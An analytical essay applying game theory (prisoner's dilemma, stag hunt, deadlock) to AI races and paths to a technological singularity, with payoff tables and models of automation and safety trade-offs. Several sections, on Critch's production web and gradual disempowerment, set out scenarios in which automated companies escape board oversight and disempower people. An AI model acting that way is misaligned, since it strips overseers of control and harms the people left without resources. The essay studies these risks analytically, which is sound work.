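# Whether unwanted large-scale technological outcomes can follow from individually rational choices

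## What the claim says and the games used to test it

A familiar claim about technology is that developers, firms or states can each choose rationally and still together produce a result that all of them would rather have avoided. Writers usually state the claim using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have applied the claim to arms races and overgrazed pastures, and now apply it to artificial intelligence, where they fear an uncontrolled technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or control.

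Suppose two developers, A and B, are working on the same powerful technology. Each can race, developing at full speed with less care, or hold back by slowing, pausing or adding safeguards. If B holds back, A does better by racing, because A gets the technology first. If B races, A still does better by racing, because otherwise A falls behind and has to live with whatever B builds. The same reasoning applies to B. So both race, neither gains a lead, and both face a technology built in a hurry, even though each would have preferred that both hold back.

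In this argument, an individually rational choice is the option that best serves the chooser's own aims, given what the chooser believes others will do. Those aims need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that people who rationally pursue any goals may achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually. If two laboratories care only about human welfare but each trusts only itself with the technology, they can end up racing as easily as two that care only about profit.

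A payoff is a number showing how highly a chooser ranks an outcome, taking into account everything the chooser cares about. Here 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and the numbers give only the order (4 is not twice as good as 2). The table below shows the two developers' payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
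| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. A can work this out from its own payoffs alone.

The cell where both race is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing only their own. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, wrote the condition as pᵢ(s) = max pᵢ(s; rᵢ) for every player i, where s is the full set of strategies and the maximum is over every strategy rᵢ that player i could switch to while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. But an equilibrium need not be good for the players. In the second of the paper's six small examples, one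 pair of moves gives each player 1, but the only equilibrium gives each player −1.

Economists call such an equilibrium Pareto inferior, meaning that another possible outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would be better for both players.

### One set of payoffs, four games

All of this depends on the order of the four payoffs. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) maps how swapping two neighbouring ranks turns one standard two-player game into another. Three such swaps produce the other games that matter most here.

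Swapping each developer's top two outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, so that joint restraint ranks above racing ahead alone, turns the game into a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can take a stag together or settle for a hare each.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now neither option is dominant. Each developer does best by matching the other, so the game has two Nash equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which both hold back. A's best choice depends on the probability, p, that A assigns to B holding back. If we treat the payoffs as real amounts, holding back brings A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), and racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only when p is above one half. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia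 of Philosophy prints, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0, so a hunter needs to be more than three-quarters sure of the partner to choose the stag.

The claim can therefore hold in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two developers who doubt each other can both race, each choosing rationally given their beliefs, and reach a result that both rank below one they could have reached together. Credible reassurance would solve this problem, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer does better by racing even when certain that the rival will hold back. This is why *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats the stag hunt as the easier of the two to solve.

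Swap the bottom two ranks of the stag hunt and the conflict disappears.

| Harmony | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now dominant, and each developer gets the best outcome without trusting or even considering the other. Bruns calls this table Concord, or No Conflict. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, reserves the word "harmony" for players who would rather hold back alone than race alone. That preference requires one more swap, of the middle two ranks, and holding back stays dominant. His example is a country of convinced free-traders, who think open markets are best for themselves whatever tariffs other countries set.

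The last game comes from the prisoner's dilemma again, this time by swapping its middle two ranks.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. But both prefer this outcome to joint restraint, so neither would gain from a treaty to stop racing. Oye applies this reasoning to the Cold War, arguing that if the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred arms racing to arms control, conflict was inevitable and there was no failure of cooperation to explain.

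In practice, a rule with an enforceable penalty can do this reordering by moving racing alone from first to second in each player's ranking of outcomes. Bruns describes such sanctions as a way of turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the players still need reasons to trust each other.

The two developers don't have to rank the outcomes the same way either. Both can end up racing even if only one has a dominant reason to race. If A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the stag hunt, B would prefer to hold back if A did too. But B knows that A will race regardless, in which case B gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although A would have got 3 and B would have got 4 if both had held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the name "common knowledge" dilemma for games like this one, because the argument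 that both will race requires B to know A's ranking and to know that A is rational.

### From two players to many

Two texts of the 1960s extended the idea from pairs to large groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the assumption, then common across the social sciences, that people with a shared interest will act on it. Each member of a large group bears the full burden of contributing, receives a small share of the benefit, and benefits from what others contribute anyway. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members will therefore not contribute voluntarily, even when they all agree on the goal and the method, and that they must be coerced or individually rewarded for helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* identifies this structure as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

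The biologist Garrett Hardin published the other text, a six-page article in *Science*, in 1968. Most of it argues for coercive limits on population growth, but people remember it for a scenario about herders who share an open pasture, which Hardin took from the nineteenth-century economist William Forster Lloyd. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 of damage to the grass, a loss all ten share equally. A herder who adds a cow gains 10 and loses 2, so he is 8 better off than if he hadn't added it, whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each gains 10 and loses 20. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

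The scenario was a thought experiment, and real commons have often turned out better. Bruns cites research by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others, who found many communities that wrote and kept their own rules for sharing land or water. The analogy with the prisoner's dilemma is also looser than people tend to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an unused pasture isn't ideal either, and that the best result is limited use. Similarly, the alternative that developers would prefer to a reckless race is seldom no technology at all.

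Olson held that the argument applies less strongly to small groups. Their members may voluntarily supply some of the common good, though usually less than they would all like, and the largest member tends to bear more than a fair share of the cost. When a technology has only a few serious developers, they resemble a small group more than a nation of taxpayers.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has drawn out another difference between pastures and races. A herder who adds a cow while the others show restraint harms each of them a little. A state that keeps its weapons while every other state disarms can subjugate them, which would leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. In situations like the second, players defect out of fear as well as greed, and promises to cooperate give little protection unless every player makes one.

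### What "unwanted" can mean

A result is unwanted in the strict sense when every chooser ranks it below another result they could have reached together. By this definition, mutual racing is unwanted in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt but not in deadlock, even if it looks bad to outsiders.

An outcome that suits the choosers can still harm everybody else. Two firms in deadlock both prefer to race, while the public bears the risk of an accident. Since neither firm wants an agreement, a regulator or a court has to make them take the harm into account. Cooperation among the choosers can even be the problem. Olson includes cartels among the organisations that serve a common interest, but the interest they serve is in higher prices, which their customers pay. Harm that falls only on outsiders is serious, but it is a different failure from the one in the opening case.

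The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how interacting choices produce outcomes that "might have been intended by none of the agents". Unintended outcomes can be welcome. In the harmony game, neither developer aims at the other's benefit, yet both get their first choice. The famous example is Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that self-interested trade serves the general good. The economist Avinash Dixit, in a passage that Econlib quotes, calls collective action problems arguably the most important class of the invisible hand's failures. Showing that nobody planned an uncontrolled singularity would therefore prove little. An accident in a single laboratory would also be unplanned, and it need not involve a game.

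### Logic, technology and people

Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from treating questions about logic, particular technologies and how people behave as the same question.

As a matter of logic, one example is enough to show that individually rational choices can lead to an unwanted result. The prisoner's dilemma is such an example if it is rational to take the option that does better whatever the others do. Some philosophers reject that premise and argue that rational agents who reason alike would cooperate. Facts about AI or weapons have no bearing on that dispute.

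It is much harder to establish whether a given technology has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the possibility proof doesn't help. Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts that scholars had used them to explain. Drawing on the medical teacher's advice to think of horses before zebras, Oye turned this warning into a rule of thumb that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. Two laboratories racing each other look the same in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt between mistrustful rivals and in deadlock. The games differ in how the laboratories rank outcomes that did not happen, which nobody can infer from the race alone.

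Work on AI has mostly assumed the payoffs. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models developers' commitments to ethical principles as a dilemma in which no one has an individual incentive to cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios, classes races for new capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister does best by accelerating work on autonomous weapons while the rival state limits its own. The scenario stipulates this ranking, so it illustrates the structure of the game but is not evidence that real ministers rank the outcomes this way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* leaves open whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem.

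People may not choose as the theory describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether the theory's idea of rationality is justified from whether the theory predicts behaviour. In early 1950, when the prisoner's dilemma was new, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The equilibrium required the players to defect every time, but they did not. The theory had failed to predict their behaviour, but Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game that people play only once.

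The distinction affects how one would respond to a race. Better information might stop developers who race because they misjudge the danger, but it would not stop those who clearly see that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mistaken beliefs about rivals are harder to classify. A developer who races only because of a false report that the other side is racing has chosen rationally by the definition above, since the choice fits the belief, but the payoff table cannot show whether it was reasonable to believe the report.

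## Different paths to a technological singularity and the choices behind each

In some accounts of how a singularity could come about, two developers decide whether to race. In others, it results from many thousands of ordinary business decisions, and most of the people making them never think about a singularity. To test whether individually rational choices could lead to an unwanted outcome on any of these paths, we need to know who is choosing, what they gain, and at what point their choices add up to something they would reject.

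### Vinge's four routes

The best-known list of paths comes from *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence in one of four ways. Developers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

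The first route rests on an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

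On this path, only a few people make the choices, and they know roughly what they are trying to build. Each laboratory or government hopes for a first-mover advantage, the extra value of having a technology before a rival does. Vinge thought this attraction was strong enough to defeat any ban. The builders would start to regret their choices once machines were improving machines faster than anyone could check them. After that, winning the race would not protect the winner. The two-developer games fit this path best.

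Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification. He thought it a much easier road than pure AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wrote that it was advancing, in most cases "not even recognized for what it is by its developers". His examples include software for group work, mobile access to networks, and artificial limbs that connect to nerves. A company that makes a better artificial hand gains customers, and the customers get a hand that works, but neither is choosing a singularity. If they would object to any step, it would be a late one, perhaps when amplified users have become so capable that everyone else must amplify themselves too or lose their say. Vinge had hoped this road would prove safer than AI, but he worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

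### Would intelligence explode?

Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but leaves open how much better it would be and how long the work would take. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) challenges the argument on these points in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that others expect to follow.

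He criticizes, among others, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the speed of AI improvement as the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose AI does the designing itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If improvements stay equally hard, I grows at the rate aI, where a is a constant, and growth is exponential. If difficulty is instead inversely proportional to I, the rate is aI² and growth is hyperbolic. Starting from I₀, intelligence at time t is then I₀/(1 − aI₀t), which reaches infinity at the finite time t = 1/(aI₀). In Bostrom's own hyperbolic model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

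Thorstad thinks so strong a claim needs strong evidence, and that the available evidence points the other way. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a circuit between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and only huge increases in spending and staff made up for it. A single slow component can also hold back a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Chips also run into limits of energy, money and physics. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. Thorstad also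 warns against extending growth curves, citing a 1960 model in which hyperbolic growth made the world's population infinite by 2026.

Some of Thorstad's argument is weaker than it looks. The chess and Go ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not matter much to research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. His argument counts against growth through many orders of magnitude, but not against the possibility of a machine that merely does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, which is all that several of the other paths require.

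By 2026 AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and part of the dispute had shifted to how much progress this could produce. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that laboratories could reach superintelligence in private even if they automated all their research. Models get good at what they can practise, and Reed argues that most work gives them nothing to practise on. The internet holds plenty of advice about how to close a deal, but nothing like the huge stores of working code from which models learned to program. Simulation would not fill the gap, because much of what a model has to learn is how customers and rivals will react, and those reactions have not happened yet. Reed admits that part of this argument is a guess. If it is right, developers cannot complete even the AI route alone. They need thousands of other firms to use the systems and share the results,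 and those firms then help bring about the outcome without having entered any race.

### An economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out a path to a singularity through brain emulations, which doesn't require anyone to design a superior mind. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if emulations arrived before any other kind of human-level AI. Their owners could copy them like software, so the number of workers could grow as fast as the supply of computers.

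Hanson told Gizmodo that this would push the wage for a job down to the cost of running one emulation, plus its share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates to compete. If training costs a million dollars and there are a million copies, it adds only a dollar to the cost of each. As with an extra cow on Hardin's pasture, whoever makes one more copy gains as long as the wage is higher than these costs, but the resulting fall in wages hits every emulation in the same line of work. Governments could set a minimum wage, but Hanson thought this might put their own territory at a disadvantage, so they too would have a reason not to act alone.

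Whether the choosers would reject the result is less clear. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and expected most emulations to value their lives, even short or hard ones. He preferred accepting emulations, or at worst taxing them, to trying to delay them. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, humans live comfortably on the margins while emulations work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. The economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely that people would keep consuming well above subsistence, while the far more numerous machines would not.

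Those comfortable humans need an income other than wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* concludes that human wages will quite plausibly fall below subsistence in the long run, once land and energy limit production. People who own land or shares could still be rich, but those with only their labour to sell would be harmed by choices that others made.

### The ascended economy

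In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "ascended economy". *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes it as a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company pursues profit through people who all want something besides profit. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life. Its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice.

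Now let the company automate one role at a time.

| Replacement | Who decides | What they gain | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A design algorithm for the inventor | The chief executive | Better batteries at lower cost | The wish to improve human life |
| Robots for the workers | The chief executive | Lower costs | Wages that support families |
| Management software for the chief executive | The shareholders | Better decisions and no salary to pay | The yacht |
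| An algorithm-run fund for the shareholders' own judgement | The savers | Higher returns and lower fees | Human owners who watch the company |
| Trucks that haul raw materials for the family car | The management software | Larger orders | The drive to soccer practice |

Each replacement is profitable, and the people who decide on the first four have no reason to regret them as investors, because they still own the fund and can spend its returns as they like. Trouble starts at the last row, where no human is making the decision any more, and only if the same thing has happened everywhere, so that automated companies mine, build and ship for one another and their growing output no longer reaches anybody.

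Alexander himself saw a difficulty with this ending. The first companies have to sell to people, because there are no other buyers. Later companies can sell to earlier ones, but the chain still depends on what people want. Similarly, if one fund owns another, and a third owns that, a human investor should still be at the end of the chain of ownership. He could imagine people dropping out only by accident. A company that turns steel into mining robots and a company that uses mining robots to produce steel could in principle trade with each other forever, even if no person wanted either product. Small errors could also build up along the chain. If each of a hundred layers of companies passed on 99 per cent of what the layer before it wanted, the last would serve only about 37 per cent of what people originally wanted.

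So the argument from profit does not by itself show that the battery company would end up in an economy without people. Alexander's more troubling point concerns companies that still have human owners. Firms already pollute and lobby when it is profitable, and governments restrain them with rules. Software that could run a company better than any person would also be better at finding loopholes, so regulators would have to get its goals right in advance. Shareholders who each gained from handing over control might then all suffer damage that none of them could stop. Alexander did not expect this future, however, and thought it more likely that superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before a whole economy could develop around it.

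### The production web and gradual disempowerment

Critch's essay includes some of the competitive pressure that Alexander's chain lacked. In its main story, developers publish software that can manage a company's staff, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms start trading mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Former employees get generous retirement packages, customers get cheap goods, and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. Eventually even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. In the end, the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

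Critch then retells the story with the steps in a different order, and the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being left behind, and countries with loose rules boom until countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group arrives even though different people lead along the way and some wander off before rejoining. If Critch is right, stopping or reforming a single company would change little.

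Critics of the story have asked why a company whose software did what its owners wanted would let them run out of water. Critch answers that boards give up oversight to keep their companies fast. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to consult less, and the company drifts a little further from what the board would have chosen. At that step the production web becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which every board wants the others to keep their checks but none wants to be the only one that does. How far this goes depends on how much supervision reduces a company's competitiveness. If the reduction is small, as the critics expect, owners can keep supervising. Critch expects it to be large early on, when the fastest companies are pulling ahead. The stories cannot settle this because they assume that slower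 firms lose.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them by voting, buying and striking, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Nobody has seen how institutions behave when they need neither human workers nor human consumers. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work.

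Nearly everyone makes the choices behind this path. Managers who hand decisions to AI get faster and better ones. Students save years of effort by not learning a skill that machines will soon have, and their choice makes the switch to machines more necessary. People who turn to an AI companion get patience that their friends may not have. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while losing their influence over where the economy goes, and many might accept that. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some cannot afford necessities. Hardly anyone would accept that, but by then people would have little power left to refuse it.

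In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of a technological singularity could cause a social upheaval before any singularity arrives, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. He is right that the slide isn't automatic, but opposition to a widely spread harm runs into the free-rider problem that Olson described. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the slide to weaken the means of opposition, as companies turn their growing wealth into influence over politics and public opinion.

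Individually rational choices can benefit the people who make them while harming others. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores what he calls a tail risk, in which economic and political elites no longer depend on other people's labour or military service. Elites then have a motive to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms, and no motive to support a basic income. But Carvalho adds that elites might lose too, because people who expect to lose to machines invest less in their own skills, so human productivity could collapse and total output could shrink.

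### Automation that shrinks its own market

Some recent economic models formalize one part of the drift. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff reduces spending in the market it sells to.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of N identical firms. A firm that automates a task saves s, the wage w minus the cost of the AI. The industry loses sales of ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where η is the share of lost pay that the displaced worker recovers elsewhere and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. Because the firms split the market equally, the automating firm bears only ℓ/N of this loss. If automation has no other costs, each firm automates whenever s is greater than ℓ/N, but automation makes the firms jointly worse off whenever s is less than ℓ.

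Suppose ten firms each pay a worker 100 for a task that an AI can do for 50. Workers spend 80 per cent of their income on the industry's products, and those who are replaced recover a tenth of their lost pay. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by 72, a loss the ten firms share equally. A firm that automates one task saves 50 and loses 7.20 in sales, so it gains 42.80 whatever the others do. The other nine lose 64.80 between them. If all ten firms automate one task each, every firm saves 50 but loses 72 in sales, which leaves it 22 worse off.

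With these numbers the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they can see it because, in the model, every firm knows exactly how layoffs reduce demand. Workers lose pay, owners lose profit, and discussion among the firms doesn't help. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole loss of 72. A basic income would support the workers but wouldn't change any firm's incentive to automate. A tax on each automated task would change that incentive if the rate were ℓ(1 − 1/N), which here is 64.80, the part of the loss that would otherwise fall on the firm's rivals.

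The dilemma takes this sharp form only if automating each task destroys more demand than it saves in costs, which is a strong assumption. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also give illustrative values in which AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30 per cent of lost pay. The saving is then twice the lost demand, so some automation raises the firms' joint profit. Competition still makes them automate more than is best for them together. If there are very many firms and each further task is harder to automate than the last, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. By the model's profit formula, they then earn exactly what they would have earned without any automation.

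The outcome depends heavily on η. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would be above one, demand would grow, and firms would automate too little. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, leaves open which of three outcomes will follow. New kinds of work may absorb people faster than AI displaces them, or labour's share of income may settle at a lower level. In the worst case, falling demand squeezes profits, firms respond by automating more, and labour's share heads towards zero. New work has roughly offset automation in the past. The paper gives reasons why AI might break this pattern, including the speed of its progress, but does not forecast that it will.

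Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, derive a stag hunt from the same loss of spending. In their model, a firm with a human team earns more from each extra customer than an automated firm does, but must pay the team even when customers are few. Suppose a team costs 100 and earns the firm an extra 0.50 for every 1 of demand in the local market. If all firms automate, demand is 150. A team would bring in 75, less than its cost, so each firm does better without one. If all firms keep their teams and the workers spend locally 80 of every 100 they earn, demand is 230. A team then brings in 115, more than its cost. Both outcomes are equilibria, but firms and workers do better in the second. A firm does better keeping its team if it expects more than five-eighths of the others to keep theirs.

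Reassurance or a temporary subsidy could therefore work here, though neither could in the other model. They may not work for long, because AI that works better unattended reduces the extra value of keeping a human team and raises the share of other firms that must keep theirs for this to be worthwhile. In Banerjee and Wang's numerical illustration, keeping the team is the only equilibrium when AI has low or medium autonomy. High autonomy produces the stag hunt, and at still higher levels each firm does better by automating, whatever the others do. Better AI can thus change firms' incentives without changing their goals.

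### How many choose, and how much they know

A race to build the most capable AI involves a few developers who know what they are building. Each is large enough to affect the result by its own decision, so they can at least try to bargain with one another. A drift toward a singularity results from the choices of millions of people, from board members to students, and most of them have no opinion about a singularity.

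Warning people where their choices lead might change less than one would hope. A firm in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model already knows where mass automation leads, and automates anyway. Knowledge would matter more to the firms in Banerjee and Wang's model, where good news about others' plans can be enough to keep a team employed. It is hard to say what warning to give the maker of artificial limbs, since neither the company nor its customers would be better off without the limb.

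The drift also has fewer points at which people could stop it. A laboratory with second thoughts can postpone training its next model, but the owners of the battery company face a series of separate proposals, each of which makes them richer, and they may never be shown one they would want to refuse.

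## The view that rational developers race to a result they all reject

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress towards a singularity would continue even if every government in the world understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only makes sure that someone else gets it first.

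Vinge made a similar argument about safety. Engineers might build rules into a superhuman mind to keep it harmless, but he thought any rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than a mind without them. Competition would then favour the more dangerous version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments, describes a milder form of this pressure in today's market. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and countries may face the same trade-off if they think others are not taking comparable measures.

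Vinge did not say how much safety competitors would give up, or whether they would stop at some level of danger. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which agreements are also hard to enforce. The hardest part of this argument to establish is that racing is the dominant strategy, and most of the formal models differ on this point.

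### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins, so a weak team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

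A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is en or more, they don't cut at all.

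With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both teams cut safety by the same amount, so each still wins half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions. The outcome is therefore unwanted in the strict sense, even though each team chose rationally.

The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. If µ is 2 and enmity (e) is 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams run a 60 per cent risk. Halving the enmity among the five cuts the risk to 20 per cent. A higher µ also reduces the risk, because it makes skill count for more, so a team gains less by cutting corners.

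Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving the teams more information could raise the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking more risk. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ, the leader's advantage in capability. This is worth doing if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so the leader keeps its safety down to that level. A leader who is only slightly ahead therefore chooses very little safety. The model is always safest when no team knows any capability, but when enmity and µ are both low, full disclosure can be safer than letting each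 team know only its own.

These results depend heavily on enmity. In the example with a 50 per cent risk, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk completely, because two developers who think a rival's success is half as good as their own give up no safety. The model also gives developers no option not to build, so some team always finishes and they choose only how carefully to work.

### RAND's two-country race

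In the RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examined when a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a prisoner's dilemma. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. One country will build AGI first and get a benefit, A, while the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c because of the added risk of disaster.

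Suppose the other country holds back. Holding back too brings an average of 0.5A + 0.5B, and racing brings (1 − x)A + xB − c. Racing is better if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side of the inequality is what a country gains from its better odds of coming first. Suppose the other country races. Holding back brings xA + (1 − x)B − c, and racing brings 0.5A + 0.5B − c. The cost c appears in both, so it doesn't affect the choice, and racing is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. If both race, their odds are even again and each has lost c compared with joint restraint. The inequality is therefore the only condition needed for a prisoner's dilemma here.

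Let A be 10, B be 2, x be 0.3 and c be 1. Racing alone improves a country's odds by 0.2, and 0.2 × (A − B) is 1.6, which is more than c.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 each, when joint restraint would have given them 6 each. If c were above 1.6, joint restraint would also be an equilibrium, which is the starting point for the opposing view. Abraham and colleagues also model countries investing over many rounds, and in that model the returns on ordinary AI along the way affect whether restraint can last.

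The inequality limits how bad the dilemma can be. Since x cannot be below zero, c must be less than half of A − B, which here means less than 4. Two racing countries therefore always expect more than B, the payoff for coming second when nobody has raced. A disaster that either country would consider clearly worse than second place fits this prisoner's dilemma only if it is unlikely enough to keep c below this limit.

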